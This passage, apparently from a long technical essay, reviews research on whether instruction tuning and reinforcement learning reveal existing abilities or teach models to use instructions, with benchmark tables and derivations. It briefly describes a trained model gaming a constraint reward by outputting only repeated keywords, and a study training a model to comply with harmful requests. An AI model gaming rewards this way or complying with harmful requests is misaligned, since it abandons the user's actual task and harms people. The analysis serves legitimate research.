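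Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers in a friendly, well-organised style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' responses from 1 to 5. The base model Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of the version that Meta had tuned with human feedback. Mistral-7B with URIAL also scored higher than its tuned version, at 4.63 against 4.44. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its tuned version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues still recommend tuning for coding, mathematics and work as an agent, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning may be less superficial than style.

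The near-equality did not hold up well on a different benchmark. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the URIAL prompt on more base models with MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up and scores each answer out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs they report. With the prompt, base Llama-2-70B scored 7.11 against the tuned version's 7.20, but the gap for GPT-4 was much wider, at 6.50 against 8.99. Much of the shortfall came from the follow-up questions. On first questions alone, the GPT-4 scores were 7.96 and 8.96. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

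Zhao and colleagues also took the prompt apart, which tells more about instructions than the overall scores do. URIAL contains written rules for the assistant as well as examples, and including or omitting the rules made no clear difference to Mistral-7B's scores. The base model gained from the examples while gaining little or nothing from the instructions. (MT-Bench measures the general quality of answers, so the model may have obeyed some of the rules without earning points for it.) They then altered the examples themselves and recorded the scores on first questions:

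| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Three questions, each with another's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Three questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Examples with only answers helped almost as much as complete question-and-answer pairs, just as in response tuning. An and colleagues found the same when they deleted the questions from URIAL. Attaching each answer to the wrong question pushed both models well below the score they had with no examples. This should have done little harm if the examples supplied only a style. The base models evidently picked up the relation between question and answer in the prompt and imitated it even when it was wrong.

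The scores in the first row of the table are surprisingly high for models that are said to ignore instructions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the settings for choosing tokens. Like Lin and colleagues, they always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, bare Mistral-7B did nearly as well as it did with the full prompt. At higher sampling temperatures, which make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, the base model did worse while the tuned model barely changed. A base model's most probable continuation may therefore be a good answer even when the usual way of sampling produces a worse one.

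### Helpful answers and exact requirements

Most of these scores come from a judge that rewards an answer for being helpful. Such a judge may prefer three excellent sentences to one dull one, even when the instruction was to write one sentence. An and colleagues therefore used InFoBench, which breaks a request into separate requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on pairs and 69% after training on replies alone, and Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%. In one case the request was for exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on replies alone wrote both the questions and the keywords, but it put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

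The amount of tuning also matters more for exact requirements. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models tuned on a full dataset with models tuned on small selections of its best examples. The selections helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results in all four settings on IFEval, which uses programs to check constraints such as length, format and required keywords. The idea that a little tuning is enough therefore applies better to getting a model to answer at all than to getting it to follow instructions exactly. The main support for the rival view, that reward teaches the model to use the instruction, comes from work that trains models with rewards for meeting exact constraints.

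Some recent results separate having an ability from showing it in an answer. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are as a story unfolds. It reports that instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models on explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit measure, tuning brought no improvement, and the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The view predicts this pattern if tuning makes existing knowledge available in answers.

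*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this view only in part. In Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, post-training reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer. The paper concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how these models represent a text, but not for the model as a whole. If post-training changes how a model reads out what it represents, it does more than reveal an ability that was already complete. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) says that the finding from the experiments without instructions needs further validation.

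### Reinforcement learning when the prior is known

None of the experiments so far isolates reinforcement learning. The clearest test of whether rewards bring out existing behaviour comes from very small models in an artificial world. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues built a text game in which a player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works on 80% of attempts and the hammer never works. For a few chests the rule has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed key always produces the same message, "nothing", so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed rule.

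If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this chest is one of them after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k},$$

because a normal key fails with probability 0.2 each time. When only one attempt remains, the hammer wins with probability $\pi(k)$ and the key with probability $0.8(1 - \pi(k))$. The hammer is the better choice once $\pi(k)$ exceeds about 0.44.

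The researchers generated 9 million games by a scripted player who switched to the hammer with probability exactly $\pi(k)$. This player hedged, for instance by using the hammer 57% of the time after two failures, although always using it then would have won more often. The researchers trained models of 10.7 million parameters on these games alone, then applied a simple form of GRPO that rewarded escaping the room in time.

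| Failures of the key | Probability that the rule has changed | Model's share for the hammer before RL | Share after RL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |

Before RL, the models split their choices in almost the same proportions as their training data. RL moved them towards the better choice in both cases, rather than always pushing them towards the key, which opens most chests. Where 30% of chests had changed, the hammer was the better choice after one failure, and RL raised its share there from 67% to 84%. The starting models already distinguished one failure from two, and the rewards made them act on that distinction more decisively.

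In this game, the context contains evidence, such as a key failing to open the chest, but no instruction to switch tools and no description of how the model will be scored. The experiment therefore shows that outcome rewards can make a model respond more decisively to something in its context. It didn't test written instructions, so any conclusion about them is an inference by analogy.

### Counting successful groups

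Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made the right action rare by using new training data in which most games came from a player who switched only after four failures, too late to count. When the hammer made up 1 in 23 of the decisions after two failures, many runs still learned to switch. When it made up 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and RL cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half.

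The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Near the boundary, the model usually learned to switch tools for all the rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine and only 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The rewards had strengthened a general habit of switching after failures, which carried over to that rule. If obeying instructions is a similarly general habit, rewarding obedience to some instructions could improve obedience to others, but this experiment does not test that.

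A single number, calculated from the base model before RL starts, predicted which runs would succeed. It counts the groups in which at least one attempt uses the new action and wins, since GRPO cannot reinforce the action from the other groups. Let $q_i$ be the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ does so, $N$ the number of attempts in a group, and $r$ the number of times the run presents each problem. The expected number of successful groups is

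$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1 - q_i)^N\right).$$

From 400 runs, the researchers fitted the chance that a run takes off, meaning that it learns to switch on more than half the rules:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47 \log_{10} D}\right).$$

About 35 successful groups give even odds. With 10 the chance is about one in ten, and with 80 about nine in ten.

For a worked count, take the study's usual budget of 102,400 attempts and let the chance of a winning switch be an invented 1% on every changed chest. Only 5% of problems have a changed chest, and on the others the hammer can't win. With groups of four, the run covers 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 have a changed chest. A group on one of these contains a winning switch with probability $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9%, so $D$ is about 50 and the formula gives a 69% chance of take-off. Larger groups divide the same attempts differently:

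| Attempts per group | Groups on a changed chest | Chance that such a group succeeds | Successful groups, $D$ | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 | 69% |
| 64 | 80 | 47% | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 92% | 18 | 23% |

The expected number of winning switches is 51 in every row. But a second win in the same group adds little, because the group already favours the hammer, so some of the wins in large groups have little effect. The experiments showed this effect. When the hammer was most frequent in this series, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or of 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, about 20 of which had a changed chest, so $D$ could hardly exceed 20. Presenting each of those 400 problems eight times created new groups, and all 10 runs took off.

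The count also explained the apparent limit at 1 in 232. When the researchers gave such runs four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 succeeded, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. One long run worked better than repeatedly restarting from the base model. With one long run, 9 of 10 trials succeeded, but only 3 of 10 did when the researchers split the same budget into eight fresh starts, because each restart discarded the previous run's progress.

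The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the recipe in twelve ways, with models from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, and the number of groups always predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. But the number of groups required changed, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. They also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a model pre-trained on real text. Even its final tuned version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it wrote invalid moves, so they could not run RL on it or test the group count in a realistic model.

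### How present is "already present"?

By this count, whether an ability is "already present" depends on how often the behaviour succeeds at the start and how much training follows. Suppose a starting checkpoint obeys an instruction, and earns the reward for it, in 1 of 1,000 attempts. A run with 10,000 groups of eight can expect about 80 successful groups. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the same run can expect 0.8, and would need about 44 times as many groups to reach 35 successful ones. By the puzzle's formula, the first run would very probably learn the behaviour and the second almost certainly wouldn't. Both models have the ability at the start, though the second shows it 100 times less often. An observer might still say that RL brought out an existing ability in the first model and that the second lacked it. With enough training, RL would then seem to have created the ability in the second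 model.

The claim that a base model already has an ability excludes almost nothing unless it includes a limit on the number of attempts, because language models give every possible text some probability above zero. Even an untrained network that chose at random among 32,000 tokens would write any given five-token answer about once in $3 \times 10^{22}$ attempts, and nobody would say that it already had the ability to answer.

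Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, arrive at a matter of degree by another route. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to make it perform a task $T$ at a level $\delta$. Formally, this is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level when it can use the model's weights $\theta$:

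$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure can compare LIMA and URIAL. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Pre-training made such performance possible, but getting the most out of a pre-trained model often took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude. The researchers decline to name a length below which adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

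The two measures can give different results for the same model. Hewitt and colleagues' rules make a very short program, and they raised Llama-2-7B's win rate tenfold, so by program length much of the model's ability to answer was easy to bring out. An RL run doesn't have that program and learns only from the answers the model samples. If good answers are rare enough, the run may end before the model has sampled enough of them to learn from. To claim that RL merely brought out the use of instructions, a researcher would therefore need to report how often the starting checkpoint already followed them and how many groups of attempts the run contained.

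## The view that reward teaches the model to read the instruction

Suppose a training set contains the same question twice, once with the instruction "Answer in capital letters" and once with "Answer in lower case". The grader gives 1 to an answer in the requested case and 0 to any other. A model that ignores the instruction writes capitals with the same probability $p$ both times. Its expected reward is $p$ on one prompt and $1 - p$ on the other, which averages to one half for any $p$. To get a higher average, the model has to make its answers depend on the instruction. On this view, this is how reward teaches a model to read instructions. "Reading" here means only that the content of the instruction changes the output, which is what the opposite-instruction contrast measures.

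The argument depends on what the grader rewards. If it gives 1 to capitals under both instructions, a model that ignores the prompt's last line can earn full marks. The grader in *DAPO* works like this, since it rewards the correct answer to a mathematics problem and no prompt asks for a wrong one. (Rewards of this kind might even weaken the use of instructions, as the view that training stores the objective in the weights holds.)

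### The optimum of KL-regularised training

Many reinforcement-learning methods maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, give the objective for a model $\pi$ as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

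For a single prompt, rearranging the terms gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

$$\text{with} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $\pi$. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which is when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. At the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

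This has the same form as the earlier calculation, where every good reply shares a common factor, but here the factor depends on the instruction whenever the reward does.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.25 and every answer is either in capitals or in lower case. A reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the rewarded case by $e^4$, or about 55, which adds 4 to its log-odds. In an invented example, the starting checkpoint writes in capitals 10% of the time when asked for capitals and 8% of the time when asked for lower case.

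| | Capitals requested | Lower case requested | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 8% | 2 | 0.25 |
| Reward for matching the request | 86% | 0.2% | 86 | 8.25 |
| Reward for capitals whatever the request | 86% | 83% | 3 | 0.25 |

A researcher who tested only the request for capitals would see the same rise, from 10% to 86%, under both rewards. The request for lower case separates them. In general, if $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the reward for capitals minus the reward for lower case under the two instructions, then

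$$\text{new contrast} = \text{old contrast} + \frac{d_+ - d_-}{\beta},$$

with both contrasts in log-odds. The matching reward has $d_+ = 1$ and $d_- = -1$, so it adds 8. The reward for capitals has $d_+ = d_- = 1$ and adds nothing.

If the starting checkpoint wrote capitals 9% of the time under both instructions, so that the old contrast was zero, it would still end at 84% under one and 0.2% under the other. In the algebra, reward can therefore create a dependence on the instruction where there was none, which is inconsistent with the view that training only brings out an existing ability.

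### A larger instruction effect without better reading

The same algebra shows that an instruction's effect can grow in percentage points without the model getting better at reading the instruction. Suppose a model shows some behaviour 2% of the time without an instruction and 3% with one, and training then rewards the behaviour on every prompt. If this adds 3.5 to both log-odds, the rates become 40% and 51%. The instruction's effect has grown from 1 percentage point to 10, but the model reads no better than before, because the odds of the behaviour are still about 1.5 times as high with the instruction as without it.

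The instruction effect grows because a fixed gap in log-odds covers more percentage points near 50% than near 0%. The effect shrinks again near 100%. Adding 8 to the log-odds instead of 3.5 would give 98.4% and 98.9%, a difference of only half a percentage point. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that moderate training had taught the model to read the instruction and that further training had reversed this.

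### Where the derivation stops applying

Some runs have no penalty. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ to 0 for its base models, which leaves $r/\beta$ undefined. Any model that always earns the highest reward is then optimal, however little it resembles the starting checkpoint. Even a small penalty constrains very little. Wang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001, at which a difference of 0.1 in reward would multiply the relative odds of two answers by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. No real run gets that far, so the change depends mostly on the amount of training.

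The formula also raises the probability of rewarded answers that the model never samples. A real run can't learn from those answers, so the count of successful groups matters.

Another difficulty is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes capitals more probable after "Answer in capital letters" may also make them more probable after "Answer in lower case", until other updates make the network respond differently to the two instructions. But shared weights are also the only way training on some instructions could improve obedience to others. The formula predicts no change for an instruction that never appears in training, because there is no reward for it, so only experiments can show whether a model that learns to read some instructions also reads new ones.

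### Training on exact constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, provide the main evidence that reward teaches the model to read the instruction. They took ordinary requests from a public dataset and added one or more constraints that a program can check, such as using a given word a set number of times. The constraints came from 29 new templates and the 25 in IFEval, a benchmark of such constraints. The researchers trained models with GRPO, usually with 16 answers per prompt, and the reward depended only on whether each answer met its constraints.

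They then tested the models on IFBench, a new benchmark of 300 prompts whose 58 constraints do not appear in the training data. One constraint requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. The starting checkpoints included base models and models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. One of these was the open model Tülu 3 after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

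| Starting checkpoint | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | not tested | 88.2 | not tested | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | not tested | 87.8 | not tested | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | not tested | 70.4 | not tested | 46.6 |

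The paper's text differs slightly from its tables. The text gives 54.7 for the Qwen base model on IFBench and describes Tülu's improvement as 28.9 to 45.9. The 28.9 is the score of the released Tülu 3, which had already had some reinforcement learning. The run started from the DPO checkpoint, which scored about 25.5, so it gained around 19 points. With 300 prompts, each IFBench score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance can't explain the gains of 15 to 28 points in the table.

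A general improvement in replying can't account for them either. One group of IFBench constraints governs the choice of words, for example by requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. On this group, Tülu's score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Hardly any text meets such a constraint by accident, so the model would score close to zero without the instruction, and nearly all of its score with the instruction is due to the instruction. No single habit could satisfy the whole benchmark, because one constraint requires every word to be on a new line and another forbids any white space.

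Better execution is harder to rule out. The starting checkpoint may have followed the alphabet for eight words and then made a mistake, which would also have scored zero. Pyatkin and colleagues designed their training templates to practise skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. Some of the gain on new constraints probably comes from that practice. To measure how much, a researcher would have to separate the starting checkpoint's failed attempts from answers that show no sign of the constraint.

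Two of the paper's other experiments give more direct evidence about whether the model reads the instruction. One of the templates limits the number of sentences. The researchers trained with limits between 20 and 40, then tested with limits between 1 and 20. A model that always wrote fifteen sentences would have met every limit in training without reading the number, but would have failed many of the tests. Runs with separate training and test ranges did consistently worse on IFEval than runs whose training range matched or included the test range. The view predicts this, because a model that can earn the reward with a fixed habit doesn't have to read the instruction. However, practice at the tested lengths would also have helped.

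In the other experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues left out one category of constraint at a time. Omitting keyword or length constraints hurt IFEval scores most, while omitting constraints on letter case or format barely mattered. Keyword and length constraints contain a different word or number each time, so meeting them depends more on reading the instruction. But the starting checkpoint already met 94% of the format constraints, so omitting those could do little harm.

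### The missing scores for untrained base models

Pyatkin and colleagues did not test the base models before training, saying that these models have no chat template. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports an IFEval score of 41.1% for one of them, the base Qwen2.5-7B. Pyatkin and colleagues report 87.8% after training, which suggests a gain of about 47 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the two papers used different prompts and settings.

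Much of that gain may come from the model learning to stop rather than learning to read constraints. The untrained model's answers on IFEval seem to have averaged about 12,000 tokens, which suggests that it often failed to stop. An answer that runs on for pages breaks a word limit, even if it was within the limit at the point where it should have ended. Hewitt and colleagues made a base model stop with a hand-written rule that contained no information about the request, so a model can learn to stop without learning to read the instruction.

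*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) strengthens this doubt. It applied reinforcement learning to a range of base models using only about 8,000 mathematics examples, and reports significant gains on IFEval. That training never rewarded different answers under different instructions, so the capital-letters argument cannot explain the gains. To show that rewards for constraints teach a base model to read the instruction, a researcher would have to show that they raise its score more than mathematics training does. Pyatkin and colleagues did not train a model for that comparison. Its absence weakens the evidence from IFEval more than the evidence from IFBench, where the tuned starting checkpoints already wrote complete replies and still improved a great deal.

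The base models ended with IFBench scores 2 to 10 points higher than those of the tuned models from the same paper. The researchers credit reasoning for this. They gave the base models a template that told them to reason before answering, and allowed them up to 10,240 tokens instead of their standard 2,048. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that earlier tuning gets in the way. Extra tokens to plan and count would help a model carry out instructions whether or not it reads them any better.

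### Parts of the prompt that earn no reward

The training weakened abilities that the reward did not cover. After training, the Qwen base model scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval, where a judge rates answers to ordinary requests, and 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute these scores to the model having had no other post-training. That can't fully explain the mathematics score, because Wang and colleagues measured 81.5 on GSM8K for the same base model without further training. The two tests may have used different prompts and different ways of extracting the answer, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Scores fell far less in the Tülu run, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K and from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval.

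In one example from the paper, the prompt contains a problem about the price of potted flowers and several constraints, including a minimum of 972 words and a list of required keywords. The trained model outputs nothing but the keywords, repeated in bold. When GPT-4.1 judged answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, it rated the starting checkpoint's answers higher than the trained model's.

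The formula for the optimum predicts this kind of neglect. In another invented example, again with $\beta = 0.25$, the reward depends only on the constraint:

| Kind of answer | Before | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task and meets the constraint | 5% | 55 | 52% |
| Does the task only | 90% | 1 | 17% |
| Meets the constraint only | 3% | 55 | 31% |
| Does neither | 2% | 1 | 0.4% |

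Compliance with the constraint rises from 8% to 83%, while the share of answers that do the task falls from 95% to 69%. The task is also an instruction in the prompt, so this model now follows one instruction more often and another less often. At most, rewards teach a model to read the parts of the prompt that the reward depends on.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second reward. If an answer met at least some of the constraints, they added 1 to its reward when a general reward model scored it above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the starting checkpoint's 33.5, but only 30 on IFBench, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. The added reward may not be the only cause, because this run used 8 answers per prompt instead of the usual 16 and its scores are from step 1,100.

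*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of these drawbacks by grading more of the prompt. Its 22,000 training instructions average 6.2 constraints each. Programs check the constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judges those on content and style. The reward is the average of two scores, one for meeting every constraint checked by programs and one for meeting every constraint judged by the model.

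| Test | Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | With RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| CFBench (many types of constraint) | 63.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Multi-IF, third turn of a conversation | 40.3 | 54.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| SysBench (rules set before a conversation) | 33.2 | 54.7 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
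| GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.0 |

Peng and colleagues also trained a version of the Tülu model using only the programs to grade responses, which left about 78% of the constraints ungraded. Its CFBench score was 59.0, lower than before any reinforcement learning. The prompts were the same, but the model no longer got any reward for obeying their constraints on content and style. This is some of the best evidence that the reward determines which instructions a model learns to follow.

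### Transfer to other instructions and contexts

The training data for *VERIF* covers only five types of constraint, but the trained models improved on most of the types in IFEval. Scores did not improve on the rule about how an answer starts and ends, or on the choice of language, where they were already perfect. The data consists of single requests in English, yet the models improved on conversations in several languages and on following standing rules that come before a conversation. Peng and colleagues suggest that patterns of instruction following may be general by nature.

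They also report a result that favours the rival view, that training brings out an existing ability. Before reinforcement learning, both of their models were more than 20 percentage points more likely to meet all the constraints at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. The starting checkpoints could therefore already write many of the answers that meet the constraints. This doesn't rule out that training teaches the model to read the instruction. In the capital-letters example, a model that ignores the instruction and writes capitals 9% of the time would almost certainly produce them at least once in 64 attempts.

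Other results show narrower transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either on single requests with a constraint or on conversations in which the last message asks the model to rewrite an earlier answer to satisfy a constraint. Before training, the model scored 31.3 on single requests with new constraints. Training on single requests raised this to 45.9, training on conversations raised it to only 34.7, and training on a mixture of the two raised it to 54.8. If the model had simply learned to read constraints wherever they occur, training on conversations should have helped much more.

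*Instructions are all you need* (2025) also found uneven gains from reinforcement learning that takes its rewards from the instructions, without outside supervision. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 5.0 points each on IFEval and CFBench, 2.5 on AgentIF and only 0.4 on MultiChallenge.

The Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether such training improves the use of context more widely (*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, 2026). They hypothesized that better instruction following helps a model learn from a long prompt. The team applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in two stages. The first used 13,000 instructions with checkable constraints. The second used 10,000 questions about long documents, into which the team had inserted distractors or local rules, such as a temporary protocol that overrides what the document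 says. They kept only questions whose answer depended on both the document and the inserted text.

This second stage resembles the capital-letters case, because a model that ignores the inserted rule gets the answer wrong. After both stages, the model scored 82.0 on IFBench, compared with 70.2 for the original Qwen model. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 on the same benchmark. On LongBench V2, a test of long-document understanding, the trained model scored 62.4, compared with 59.0 for the original.

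The gain on long documents is weak evidence for the hypothesis. LongBench V2 has 503 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points and a difference of 3.4 could be partly chance. The team also did not report scores after the first stage alone. The second stage consisted of multiple-choice questions about long documents, like those in LongBench V2, so practice with the format might have produced the whole improvement.

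### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation and preferences

The capital-letters argument also applies to imitation. If half the replies a model learns to imitate are in capitals and half are in lower case, it predicts them better by using the instruction. For the view to be about rewards in particular, reinforcement learning has to add something beyond supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It might, because it trains on the model's own answers. When the model ignores an instruction, the update makes that answer less probable, while imitation only trains it on a better one.

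Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, starting from the same two Tülu checkpoints.

| Starting checkpoint and training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| with DPO on constraints | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| with GRPO on constraints | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After general DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| with DPO on constraints | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| with GRPO on constraints | 89.7 | 30.6 |

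GRPO beat preference training by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, whose templates the researchers used in training. On the new constraints of IFBench, it led by 3.4 points from one checkpoint and 1.3 from the other, differences that could be due to chance on a test of this size. From the second checkpoint, preference training produced three quarters of the gain that GRPO did. GRPO's large advantage is therefore on familiar constraints, where a model can improve through practice without getting better at reading unfamiliar instructions.

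Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, found a clearer advantage on new constraints. They trained three instruction-tuned models on the same 16,000 prompts. For supervised fine-tuning the models imitated GPT-5's replies, and for DPO they learned to prefer those replies to weaker ones from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward was the share of constraints that an answer met. The IFBench scores were:

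| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Ordinary RL | RL with rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.8 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.2 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.9 | 31.3 | 27.9 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning beat imitation by 1.8 to 5.6 points, and DPO made all three models slightly worse. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because it used the model's own answers while the other methods used another model's. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers would show whether the rewards matter or only the source of the answers.

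Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, starting from base models. They rewarded answers for similarity in meaning to the human-labelled reply to the same prompt. On one of their two datasets, Qwen2.5-7B won 26.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons after reinforcement learning and 21.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Doing both in turn gave 30.7%, so the two methods do not teach exactly the same thing. But because the reward measures general similarity, an answer could receive most of it while breaking a limit on length or format.

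The last column of the table above comes from the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which comes closer than the other experiments to rewarding the model for reading the instruction. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe in capitals that mentions mascarpone, and the model mentions mascarpone but writes in lower case. The answer earns a reward of 0. The method then deletes the request for capitals from the prompt and gives the same answer a reward of 1. Training on this comparison, which ordinary GRPO never makes, makes the lower-case answer less probable when the prompt asks for capitals and more probable when it doesn't.

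The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning for all three models on all seven of the paper's instruction-following tests, and by about 4 points on IFBench. The researchers also show two prompts on which the trained models pay more attention to the words that state the constraints, but two prompts are too few to establish a pattern, and attention to a word need not change the answer. The improvement also might not come from comparing instructions, because rewriting the prompt turns failures into successes, which gives the model something to learn from on prompts where every attempt had failed. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that adds the successes without scoring the same answers under the original instruction, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

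## The view that training stores the objective in the weights

On the view that training stores the objective in the weights, much reinforcement learning resembles the grader that rewards capitals whatever the request. It trains the model to produce a behaviour regardless of the prompt. The model may then seem to follow an instruction that calls for this behaviour, even though it would have done the same without the instruction. The habit becomes apparent when the model is told to do the opposite and still produces the trained behaviour.

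Suppose a model advises people choosing between a small payment now and a larger one later, and training rewards it on every prompt for recommending the later payment. The invented figures below give the percentage of answers that recommend waiting.

| | No instruction | "Recommend the later payment" | "Recommend the earlier payment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| After training, if the habit outweighs the instruction | 98 | 99.8 | 86 |
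| After training, if the instruction has no effect | 98 | 98 | 98 |

In the middle row, training has added 4 to the log-odds in every column, as the formula predicts for a reward that doesn't depend on the instruction. The model now follows the request for the earlier payment 14% of the time, down from 90%, although the request shifts the log-odds as much as before. A more forceful instruction might still work on this model. In the bottom row, the model no longer uses the instruction at all, so rewording it wouldn't help.

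### Written principles against a trained preference

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested conflicting instructions on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been instruction-tuned. They used two sets of nearly 300 questions each, one offering a choice between a safe option and a gamble, and the other between an immediate reward and a larger delayed one. They trained four models, one to prefer each of these options, and gave each model a score of 1 for recommending the option it was being trained to prefer and 0 otherwise. They trained a fifth model to comply with harmful requests, using another copy of Llama to score its compliance from 1 to 10.

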